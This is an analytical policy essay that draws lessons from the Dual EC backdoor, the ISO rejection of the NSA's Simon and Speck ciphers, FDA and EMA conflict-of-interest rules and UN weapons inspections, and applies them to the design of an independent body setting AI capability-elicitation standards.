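In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries voting in a subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) approved the subcommittee's draft on random-number generators, which did not include Dual EC. Only the United States objected to the whole document. It attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC, and the standard ISO published in 2005 also included it. NIST followed with its own version in June 2006. The United States had no majority in 2003, but it had the advantage of a finished text, as the global AI management standard later did in Europe.

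The people drafting the American text had plenty of warning. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied that Q could be generated another way, but that the "NSA kyboshed this idea" and had not allowed him to discuss it publicly. The other method would have made it much harder for anyone to know d. Kelsey was in a weak position to argue. He had written "here's the limit of my competence" in a draft passage on this kind of generator and asked for help from, among others, "the NSA guys".

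By 2005 members of the American drafting committee knew that a back door was possible. In 2006 researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the generator's output wasn't properly random. Dropping more bits from each number would have reduced that problem and, as it turned out, also closed the back door, but NIST published the generator unchanged. NIST added an appendix on how users could make their own constants but advised against it in the same document, and software could get government certification only with the NSA's constants.

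Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, made the danger public at a conference in August 2007. Their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, point out that the standard gave no derivation for Q. Schneier's *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* brought the problem to a wider audience that November. NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept Dual EC. Between July 2008 and March 2014, NIST issued 73 certificates for software that included the generator, according to the cr.yp.to blog (2014). Bernstein and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of RSA's products.

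On 5 September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual EC, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft revision of the standard. NIST had left the generator in place for six years after the public warning, until the leak forced it to act.

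### The review of 2014

NIST's director then asked for an outside review. The result was *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, which drew on seven experts. Three worked for Google, Microsoft and Visa. Another was chief operating officer of the American National Standards Institute, which accredits the committee where NIST and the NSA had drafted Dual EC. The law on advisory committees didn't let the seven write a joint report, so each wrote a separate one, and these reports show where they disagreed.

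The experts disagreed about how much the history proved. Ron Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, thought the generator almost certainly had a back door. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear sign that either NIST or the NSA had deliberately undermined it. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, said he couldn't tell whether NIST had been complicit. The experts had not seen NIST's correspondence with the NSA, because the NSA was still deciding what to release.

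Richard George, a former NSA technical director, had said that May that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and assumed nobody else would choose something so slow. If so, the NSA had an innocent reason to want Dual EC in the standard, but that doesn't explain why it stopped Johnson from discussing a safer way to choose Q.

NIST's dependence on the NSA was less disputed. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, concluded that NIST had "deferred extensively to NSA". The NSA had told NIST that the flaw in the output needed no fix, and NIST accepted this. At the time NIST had no expert on elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Dual EC, and its overworked staff focused on the parts they understood. One of them admitted to the reviewers that they had asked whether there was a back door, when they should have asked whether to approve a generator that could have one.

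The rules had also encouraged NIST to defer to the NSA. Under a 1989 memorandum, a working group with equal numbers from each agency reviewed NIST's security work before publication. If the two sides couldn't settle a dispute within 60 days, either could refer it to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and NIST had to wait for the outcome. The corresponding clause in the 2010 memorandum has no such procedure.

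NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended more expert staff, more use of outsiders and, where appropriate, open competitions. It said NIST could take the NSA's advice but had to be able to judge it and turn it down. Some of the individual experts were more specific:

- Rivest wanted at least two cryptographers for every standard, and suggested starting with about 40. NIST had a handful.
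- Rivest and Preneel wanted the NSA's comments on standards put on the public record.
- Ellen Richey of Visa suggested that NIST could exclude parties with a conflict of interest from final decisions on anything they had contributed.

Rivest's 40 people were for encryption standards alone, and CAISI probably has fewer than that for the whole of AI testing.

None of the seven wanted NIST to refuse the NSA's advice altogether, and the history of a 1970s cipher called DES supports them. The NSA changed some of the cipher's internal tables without explaining why, and outsiders suspected sabotage. Years later, academic researchers discovered a powerful method of attack and realised that the changes protected DES against it. But the NSA had also pushed for a shorter key, which made the cipher weaker, so it would have been a mistake either to accept or to reject everything the agency proposed.

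NIST did change its practices. It told the reviewers that it would now require standards to acknowledge every NSA contribution. NIST (2014) also lists an internal review of existing cryptographic publications among the actions the agency had begun.

### Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for devices with little computing power. In 2014 the United States proposed them to the same ISO subcommittee that had accepted Dual EC. Two of the ciphers' NSA designers became the project's editors, so they were responsible for resolving objections to their own work.

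This time the other delegations resisted. *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017) reported that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel feared the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms* (Schneier, 2017) quotes the Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman as saying, "I don't trust the designers."

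The sceptics had no working attack on either cipher, but they objected that the NSA hadn't explained the design. Cryptographers normally publish the attacks they tried on a new cipher and their reasons for thinking it will hold. The NSA released such a document only in 2017, and critics found that it mostly cited other people's research. The NSA claimed in it that attacks on every version still fell at least 25% short of the full number of rounds, the repeated scrambling steps that make a cipher strong. The critics used the NSA's own figures to calculate a margin of at most about 18% for Speck.

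To advance, the proposal normally needed support from two-thirds of the countries voting for or against it. The first ballot, 15 to 8, fell just short. The second, 15 to 7, just passed the threshold, but the experts still judged that there was no consensus. The third, 14 to 8, fell short again, although by then the NSA had dropped all but the strongest versions of the ciphers. At a meeting in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it and four abstained. The group said that it had based its decision on whether the ciphers had earned enough confidence, and that it was not judging their security. Much of what outsiders know about these meetings comes from experts who opposed the ciphers, and the NSA would presumably describe its answers more favourably.

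The defeat was only partial, because ISO published standards in November 2018 for using both ciphers in radio identification tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A different subcommittee handles those standards, and ISO confirmed the one for Simon in 2024. A state that loses in one committee can try another, so a red-lines treaty would need to specify whose elicitation standard counts.

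### If the ciphers were sound

The experts may have rejected two good ciphers. NSA attested that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit them, and its officials told Reuters, "We firmly believe they are secure." NSA also had an ordinary commercial reason to seek ISO's approval, since companies that sell to the US government are more likely to adopt a cipher that has it.

If the NSA was right, the dispute used up three and a half years of expert time and denied makers of cheap devices an approved option. That harm would be real but modest, because ISO already had other ciphers for small devices, and the small versions on which the NSA had based its efficiency claims did not survive to the end.

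Rejecting a good elicitation method could do much more harm than rejecting a good cipher. When cryptographers reject a new cipher, people keep using older ones that have survived years of attack. But if an AI body rejects a demanding test because it distrusts the government that proposed it, it will probably use a lighter test, and developers can release models that the better one would have stopped. The ISO experts could safely reject a cipher whenever they were in doubt. An AI body would sometimes have to accept a method from a state it distrusts, and would need its own testers to check it.

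### Open competitions

NIST had already run two successful competitions that gave the reviewers of 2014 a model for a better process. One produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's data, and the other produced a method for computing digital fingerprints of files. Teams from any country could submit a complete design. Others then tried to break it, and NIST narrowed the field over several rounds. Competing teams have a strong incentive to look for flaws in each other's designs and don't need permission to do so, which means nobody has to rely on an agency's assurance that a design is strong.

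Competitions are slow and expensive, and Preneel thought NIST couldn't run one for every standard. A flaw can also go undiscovered until late in a competition. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack on HAWK, a candidate in NIST's current competition for digital signatures that can withstand quantum computers. The company's Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found the attack in about 60 hours. It effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK the next day.

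Two years of expert review had not produced that attack, but Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attempts had nearly succeeded, and a person reached similar results later the same week. When so many people attack a design in public, an agency that finds a flaw can't count on being the only one that knows about it for long.

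### Could outsiders attack an elicitation standard?

The comparison with ciphers works well in one respect. Just as one successful attack shows that a cipher is weaker than its designers claimed, one higher score, reached without tuning on the scored tasks, shows that a test understated what a model can do. A technical body could publish a draft standard, pick a model that anyone can download, and offer a prize to whoever beats the official score by the most.

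Anthropic's work on AES illustrates what such contestants might find. Its researchers asked Mythos Preview to improve on the best known attacks on weakened versions of the cipher. At first the model treated this as impossible and didn't try, so the researchers sent a few short messages telling it to look for genuinely new ideas. After about three days on one version, it found the central idea for an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. A tester who stopped after the first runs would have reported that the model couldn't do it. By the end the model had produced about a billion tokens, 20 times the 50 million per task in AISI's hacking experiments. Anthropic published the prompts as written, and they give would-be attackers very little help.

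Other methods are more dangerous to publish. A technique that reliably gets pathogen instructions out of a model would help the people the red line is meant to stop, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Evaluators also have to keep their test questions private.

Unreleased models are the biggest obstacle to outside checking. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the model behind the HAWK attack was still unreleased. That hardly mattered, because HAWK's specification was public and its designers could check the attack without using the model. But a capability test examines the model itself, so outsiders who can't use it have nothing to attack. They could try the same methods on older, public models, but a test demanding enough for those may not be demanding enough for newer ones, which gain more from large budgets.

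Competitions are also too slow to set every number in an elicitation standard. In 2022, NIST issued the call that HAWK answered, and it was still choosing among candidates in July 2026. A token budget would be out of date long before a competition of that length ended.

Secrecy is much harder to interpret in AI testing than in cryptography. The ISO experts could treat the NSA's failure to explain its ciphers as a reason to reject them, because an honest designer would normally have explained them. But an honest AI institute might well refuse to publish its biological tests. When the drafting committee raised the possible back door in Dual EC, the NSA said it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way". A body setting AI testing standards would often get that kind of answer, and it would usually be true. Members from rival states would have to see the secret material themselves,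 or at least send testers they trust to look at it.

Felten pointed out that NIST could have chosen new constants at random in a public ceremony, so that nobody had to trust the NSA or NIST. A technical body could address part of this problem by choosing test questions the same way. Several institutes would contribute questions to a secret pool, and the body would draw the questions for each test at random in front of witnesses from rival states. No government could then pick the questions that suited its own companies. The draw would help much less if one or two institutes had written most of the pool, which is quite likely because few institutes build tests today.

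## Conflict rules with measured effects: drug approval committees

The ISO experts who distrusted the NSA's ciphers could not measure how much the designers' loyalties had shaped their work. Almost every conflict of interest described so far has the same problem, and drug regulation is the main exception. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes advice from more than 30 committees of outside experts, who often vote on whether it should approve a product, though the FDA makes the final decision. Public transcripts show how members voted and which financial ties they declared, so researchers can compare the two.

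### Who voted for the drug

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over poor disclosure. At least one voting participant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but members stepped aside in only about 1% of cases.

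At 76 meetings the committee voted yes or no on a particular drug. The researchers sorted members' ties into those with the sponsor (the company seeking approval) and those with a competitor. Leaving out unanimous votes, they then compared members at the same meeting who did and did not have a tie. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) extended the analysis to 172 votes, including some on vaccines and medical devices. The FDA paid for this second study.

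The table shows how many times as likely members with a tie were to vote for the product, with 95% confidence intervals. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Declared tie to | Lurie and colleagues, 2001–2004 | Ackerley and colleagues, 2001–2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the sponsor | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| a competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

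The sponsor figures are too imprecise to show much, since the first study had only 11 usable meetings in that row. In the competitor figures, members with ties to a rival company were, unexpectedly, more likely to vote in the sponsor's favor. The FDA took this as evidence that financial ties don't bias votes. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company might go with a friendlier attitude to the whole industry. In the larger sample, the effect was no longer statistically significant by this method, but it still appeared with a second method.

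Lurie and colleagues also mistakenly took a figure of 1.10 to mean that each person with a conflict of interest made the meeting 10% more likely to favour the drug. The figure describes one member's vote, not the committee's decision. Excluding every member with a conflict would have reversed none of the outcomes in their sample. In the larger sample, it would have changed seven of 139 outcomes, six of them only by creating or breaking a tied vote. The seventh was a 9–6 vote in 2007 that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, outweighed its risks for certain children under five.

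### Ties to one company and ties to several

Both studies put members paid only by the sponsor in the same category as members paid by the sponsor and its competitors. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, separated them, using 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a favourable vote with those of a member who had no ties. If a member without ties has an even chance of voting for the sponsor, an odds ratio of r turns that into a chance of

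$$\frac{r}{1+r}$$

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Chance of a favourable vote, instead of 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| Advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

One explanation is that a consultant with one client has more to lose by offending it than a consultant with five. Another is that a specialist who advises several companies is probably in demand for their knowledge, while someone who advises only one may have joined because they already believed in its drug. In that case, the payment didn't cause the vote, but excluding the adviser would still change the committee's balance of opinion.

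Ties to one company may not differ in effect from ties to several. The estimate for one company is statistically significant and the estimate for several isn't, but that doesn't show that the two effects differ. A rough calculation from the p-values suggests that if both kinds of tie had the same effect, a gap this large would appear by chance about a third of the time. The advisory-board result is stronger, although its plausible range runs from about 1.6 to 15.

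A single biased vote rarely decides the outcome. Suppose a committee has 11 members who vote independently, each with an even chance of saying yes. One member's vote matters only if the other ten split 5–5, which happens with probability

$$\binom{10}{5}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{252}{1024} \approx 25\%$$

On an 11-member committee, raising one member's chance of voting yes from 50% to 60% raises the chance of a yes majority by about 2.5 percentage points. Replacing a neutral member with someone from the sponsor's advisory board raises it by about 8 points. If five members have ties only to the sponsor, the chance of a yes majority rises from 50% to 62%. An elicitation body would recruit from such a small field that several members could easily have worked for the same developer.

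### When every company wants the same answer

Pham-Kanter's result may not count in favour of evaluators such as METR, which deals with several developers. Rival drug companies want opposite votes on a particular drug, whereas AI developers mostly share an interest in a small token budget, so ties to several of them might reinforce each other instead of cancelling out.

The nearest parallel to a vote on an elicitation standard is a meeting about a whole class of drugs, rather than an ordinary drug approval. In 2005 a committee considered the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Lurie and colleagues report that 93% of the votes by members who had consulted for the drugs' makers favoured the drugs, compared with 56% of the votes by members without conflicts. Without the consultants, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market. This is one meeting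 that newspapers had singled out, so it can't establish how often conflicted members change a committee's recommendation.

The FDA asked for the least detail at such general meetings. In the 2001–2004 sample, voting participants declared conflicts in 34% of their appearances at general meetings and 23% of their appearances at meetings on specific products. The transcripts gave no details for 60% of all conflicts declared at general meetings, compared with 14% at product meetings. An elicitation body would do most of its work in general meetings, so it shouldn't copy that exemption.

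### Why a tie may not cause the vote

Nobody assigns financial ties at random, as Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors in Gujarat, so all these studies may confuse the effect of money with the effect of whatever led a company to choose its adviser. Kyle and Camara point out in *Experts and Financial Ties* that industry ties may accompany relevant expertise. A member with a tie might vote for a drug because they understand it better, and voting records alone can't show whether that member was right.

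The data also depend on what members choose to declare. The FDA refused to give Lurie and colleagues the underlying forms. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, says that FDA staff rely on members' own disclosures and don't check other sources. The agency also screens out many people with large conflicts before they can vote. The effects were therefore measured only among members who passed screening, and an unscreened committee might do worse.

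Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether members' financial ties were associated with their votes. The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who speak at the meetings, where speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The FDA encourages speakers to disclose such ties but doesn't require it.

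Patient and consumer representatives can also have ties to company money. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined the advocacy groups in which these representatives were active. At some meetings, more than half of the representatives had connections to groups with industry ties, according to *Study*, a news report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. An AI standards body that screened only its scientists could miss similar ties between its other members and groups funded by AI developers.

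### Advice that gets worse after a warning

The easiest rule to apply is to let everyone take part and make them declare their interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested how disclosure affects the advice people give. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment, in which 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely and suggested its value in writing. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. They earned more for more accurate guesses.

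The researchers varied how they paid the advisers:

- Some earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and the estimator knew this. They suggested $16.48 on average.
- Others earned more when the guess was high, and the estimator didn't know. They suggested $20.16.
- The rest also earned more when the guess was high, but a prominent note under their suggestion told the estimator so. They suggested $24.16.

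The six jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers also recorded a private estimate, with a reward for accuracy, so the researchers could tell exaggeration from error. Advisers exaggerated by $3.32 when their interest was hidden and by more than $7 when it was disclosed.

Cain and colleagues give two explanations. Advisers who expect estimators to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate, and they may also feel less guilty once the estimators have been warned. The estimators didn't discount the advice enough.

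Disclosure's effect on advisers has replicated better than its effect on the people they advise. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, ran a similar experiment with house prices, which Sunita Sah repeated directly in 2019. Sah again found that disclosure made advice more biased. As in the original, there was little or no evidence that disclosure made recipients' estimates higher or less accurate, but when Sah pooled the two experiments, recipients did end up with less money.

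Disclosure doesn't always make advice worse. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) reports a separate series of experiments showing that disclosure could reduce bias when the setting called for putting clients first. Members of a standing committee also have reputations to protect and colleagues who can challenge them, unlike the anonymous students in the coin-jar experiment. Still, a member who has declared shares in a developer and hopes for a limit of four times the default token budget might start by proposing a limit of two times.

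Other experts may not know how to use a declaration either. Maderer (2019), in *Study*, describes an experiment in which telling journal reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest had no effect on their recommendations. Declarations are still worth publishing because outsiders need them to study how conflicts relate to votes, but they are a poor substitute for excluding strongly conflicted members from a decision.

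### Full member, non-voter or witness

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, requires experts to declare their interests and limits what those with conflicts may do. Experts with no relevant interests can participate fully. Some with conflicts may join a discussion but not vote, and others may only provide information and answer questions as expert witnesses. Current employees of drug companies are, in principle, ineligible.

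The agency tightened these rules in its *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024), which took effect in May 2025. Every cooling-off period the policy requires lasts three years (EMA, 2025). Experts can no longer work for, advise or hold a financial interest in a medical device company while they serve. According to Prescrire, an independent French drug bulletin, someone who has been an investigator in a drug trial must stay out of the agency's work on that disease for at least three years. The agency can still call that person as an expert witness.

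This arrangement would suit an elicitation body. An engineer who recently ran capability tests at a developer could answer questions, as recused members of the ozone panel can, and then leave before the members chose a budget. The engineer could still mislead the members, so at least some of them would need to know enough to ask good questions.

AI changes more in three years than drug development does. A three-year exclusion applied in December 2026 would bar everyone who had left a developer since December 2023. The former employees still eligible would have left before the first widely sold reasoning models appeared in 2024, so their inside knowledge of how to elicit a model's capabilities would be badly out of date.

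### Two companies go to court

The agency revised its policy because of two court cases, in which Pharma Mar and D&A Pharma argued that experts who helped assess their drugs had competing interests involving a rival company. Both companies used conflict rules to challenge a regulator that had not given them what they wanted.

The Pharma Mar ruling of June 2023 dealt with who counts as an industry employee. Global Compliance News explains that a university hospital with a small drug-manufacturing unit could, in principle, qualify as a pharmaceutical company. The EU's Court of Justice decided that such a hospital doesn't automatically count as one. The opposite ruling could have excluded everyone who worked there, including specialists with no connection to the manufacturing unit. A similar argument could easily arise over the EU's AI panel, which bars anyone who works for a provider of AI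 systems, because many universities release their own models.

The D&A Pharma ruling of 14 March 2024 clarified how impartial and independent the experts have to be, according to Citeline's *Conflicts Of Interest Delay Leqembi’s EU Approval*. It had an immediate effect on lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug sold as Leqembi, which the agency's neurology advisers had met to discuss three days earlier. Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* reports that the agency annulled their advice over possible conflicts of interest, for reasons unrelated to the drug itself, and that this delayed the drug's approval.

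An AI developer whose model failed a test would have good reason to check whether the committee included former employees of its competitors. If a court or arbitrator then threw out the result, the model might go on sale while the body repeated the work. A treaty could limit that risk by specifying in advance whether a model stays off the market during a challenge.

### What strict rules cost in expertise

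Strict conflict rules can leave a meeting without expertise it needs. Lurie and colleagues cite an FDA meeting on whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart. No cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

Several groups expected the revised European policy to have similar effects. BioMed Alliance (2024), which represents medical societies, warned that the policy could reduce the supply of highly qualified experts. EFPIA, the drug companies' federation, also worried about a shortage, according to Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*. EFA, a patients' federation, feared that patients who had advised companies on their needs would lose their place in the discussions. All three represent people or companies that the rules affect. Prescrire rejected the idea that good advice conflicts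 with independence, and mocked the "myth" that competing interests prove a person's expertise.

The FDA's records give a better idea of how often conflict rules exclude experts. From June 2018 to September 2024, the cancer drug committee sent 673 invitations to its meetings, and 57 of them (8.5%) ended in recusal, according to GAO. On the other non-opioid drug committees, the figure was 3.5%. The cancer committee also received 24 of the 51 waivers the FDA issued across these committees. A waiver lets someone with a conflict take part when the agency needs their expertise or considers the interest too small to matter.

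In January 2025, the FDA granted a waiver to a member of a pain drug committee who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. The FDA explains exceptions to its conflict rules in more detail than most public bodies do. It has to publish the size of such an interest and its reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting.

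In 2007, Congress set a limit on waivers that tightened each year. Two studies found that waivers became less frequent, and Congress removed the limit in 2012. Even without it, no more than 4% of meeting participants had waivers in any year from 2015 to 2024. Lurie and colleagues had already found that seven of 16 committees kept declared conflicts to at most 20% of appearances.

Medicine can apply strict conflict rules because it has many specialists, most of whom work at hospitals and universities. An elicitation body with equally strict rules would probably need waivers much more often, and members from rival states might not agree on who deserved one. It would also need published criteria. The FDA withdrew its guidance on financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, more than 13 years after a law required new guidance.

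### Removing members and choosing new ones

In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees where the law allowed, to reduce the appearance of influence. But the law still requires an industry representative on some committees, and industry representatives already had no vote. According to PharmaVoice, they typically gave background on the drug. PharmaVoice doubted that the change would make much difference.

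The government kept much stronger ways to influence the advice. The health secretary can appoint committee members directly. In 2025 the FDA also held five meetings of "expert panels", which its officials say fall outside the law on advisory committees.

In July 2026, an FDA advisory committee considered whether to ease restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The panel was due to include experts who promote the drugs (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*), and FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides, despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain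 peptides*). Because the votes were so narrow, a few different appointments could have reversed the advice.

By September 2026 the FDA was recruiting nationwide to fill committee vacancies (FDA, 2026). Strict conflict rules may have contributed, but there is no good evidence of how much. The committees were already in decline, and FAS's *Policy Entrepreneurship for Regulation, Delivery, and Evaluation of Medical Products* (2025) records complaints that the government had fewer committees and convened them less often.

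Governments can also cite conflicts of interest to remove a committee's members. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed 17 members of the vaccine committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He had previously attacked what he called "weak enforcement" of its conflict rules, although PharmaVoice cites reports that some estimates of conflicts in US health agencies were exaggerated. If a treaty let a government remove its nationals from a technical body over an alleged conflict, the government could use that power just before a vote it expected to lose. Someone independent of that government would have to judge the allegation.

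## What the cases share, and a design for an elicitation body

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a small body to check who controls AI companies, and a test of independence based on who can remove a member and who pays them. This test reveals the weakness of the American vaccine committee, but METR would pass because no developer employs or pays its staff. A developer can still refuse to give METR access to a model, so anyone designing an elicitation body also has to ask who can cut off its evidence.

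The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | Who knows most | Who appoints | Who votes | Who pays | What failed | What held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network of AI testing institutes | The leading institutes | Each government | Nobody; members agree a text | Governments | No token budget, no Chinese member | Separate tuning and scoring; full logs |
| EU and UN panels on AI | Developers | European Commission; General Assembly | The experts | The Commission; UN donors | Little access to developers' records; unpublished UN declarations | EU bar on developers' employees; Americans and Chinese signed one UN report |
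| EU code and technical standards | Companies | The Commission; national standards bodies | Chairs settled the code; national bodies vote on standards | The Commission; members' fees | Private access; undisclosed employers | Officials checked drafts against the law |
| Private AI evaluators | Developers | Developers invite them | Nobody | Donors, in METR's case | Developers control access | In Gujarat: random assignment, central pay, repeat readings |
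| Food standards | Manufacturers | FAO and WHO (scientists); governments (delegates) | Delegations | FAO and WHO, for the scientists | A six-person study; four years of deadlock | Delegates left the scientists' figures alone |
| Ozone panel | Company engineers | Governments | Experts by consensus, then governments | Often employers | Deference to methyl bromide users | Rivals checked each other's claims |
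| Encryption standards | The NSA | NIST; national bodies | NIST; countries at ISO | The US government, for NIST | NIST kept a suspect generator | Delegates rejected unexplained ciphers |
| Drug committees | Specialists, many with company ties | The agencies; the US health secretary | Experts advise, agencies decide | Partly company fees, at the FDA | Hand-picked members; unchecked declarations | Published votes; limited roles for conflicted experts |

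In every case, many of the people who know most have a stake in the answer. But the trouble usually started with the evidence, which would have been the same whoever voted. Codex delegates voted on a limit based on data from six volunteers, NIST approved a random-number generator its staff couldn't assess, and the methyl bromide committee relied on growers' accounts of their own fields.

The rules that held up gave someone with independent knowledge a reason to look for mistakes. Ozone engineers checked their rivals' claims because their employers would lose money if a false claim were believed, and Gujarat's auditors knew that someone might repeat their readings. But only the Gujarat reform had a randomised comparison. The other rows show what happened under a rule, which the rule may not have caused, and some of these cases are well known because they went wrong.

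### Different people for different jobs

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) that no single institution can assess AI risks with enough speed, rigour and political support. Including more countries wins support but slows the work, and relying on peer-reviewed research leaves out AI companies' latest data. They recommend two separate reports, a broad one that governments help to write and a faster one by independent scientists. An elicitation standard can't come in two versions, but different people can work on different parts of it.

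Developers are useful members for the evidence they can supply. Their engineers will sometimes give slanted answers, but that matters less if the body can rerun the tests. Rival developers, security companies and foreign institutes should also be able to submit evidence, and they don't need a vote to do so.

The drafters should have run the tests themselves and should not work for an AI developer. A few should come from outside the field, such as penetration testers. The panel should choose its own drafters, which the EU's panel can't do. It should also record who proposed each number, as NIST now does with contributions from the NSA.

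Governments, not experts, have to decide whether the red line should stop a lone criminal or a well-funded gang. If the treaty names the attacker, experts can estimate what that attacker could spend and convert it into a token budget. Leaving the choice to experts would hide a political decision in a technical figure. Europe's code leaves it to the companies.

Once the experts have a draft, governments should accept it or send it back with reasons, without editing the numbers. They would also have to decide quickly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals that would regulate models above a set amount of training computation. One proposal would have states review the threshold at least once a year, while other researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months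 between model releases at the leading labs. At that pace, each lab would release about six models between annual votes.

### Borrowed inspectors

The body's staff would run the tests, and the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq show how much it matters who employs them. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Governments lent it almost all its experts and paid their salaries. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, reports that many countries sent their best people in the early years and less experienced ones later.

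The United States used this arrangement to gather intelligence for itself. In January 1999 it confirmed that it had installed equipment, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept coded radio traffic between Iraq's security services. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* says that the Americans reportedly passed on the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a second operation, which the Washington Post reported that March. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras and hid antennas in it to listen to the Iraqi military, reportedly without UNSCOM's knowledge. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman who acknowledged intelligence gathering but said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM.

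On 17 December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its organisational plan, published the following April, said that most staff would be UN employees and that the chairman could accept experts on loan only in special circumstances (United Nations 2000). The UN Charter forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government. A minister told Parliament that UNMOVIC did not have to tell the British government when it hired British nationals (Hansard 2002).

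Funding changed less than staffing between UNSCOM and UNMOVIC. In its early years UNSCOM relied on donations and frozen Iraqi assets, and its chairman spent much of his time looking for funds. After Iraq accepted the UN's oil-for-food programme in 1996, 0.8% of the oil revenue went to UNSCOM, and UNMOVIC inherited this arrangement. Iraq therefore paid for its own inspection under both bodies but did not control the budget.

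UNMOVIC also bought most of its equipment, so it could train inspectors on it in advance. That reform deserves as much attention as the employment contracts, because making every inspector a UN employee would not have revealed the antennas that were reportedly in equipment American technicians installed and ran. An elicitation body that ran its tests on software borrowed from a government would face a similar risk.

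### What UNMOVIC lost

By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and UNMOVIC kept perhaps a third of the experienced people. When inspections resumed in November 2002, three-quarters of the roughly 270 inspectors had never worked in Iraq, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors*. Tim McCarthy, a former inspector, told the newspaper that he had needed five or six visits to begin to grasp the scope of the weapons programmes. The new employment rules don't explain all of this loss, since there had been no inspections in Iraq for almost four years. Squassoni's *Iraq* (2003) explains that critics also thought the best specialists would not give up seniority and benefits for a short UN contract. Some American officials reportedly avoided this by taking leave from their government jobs.

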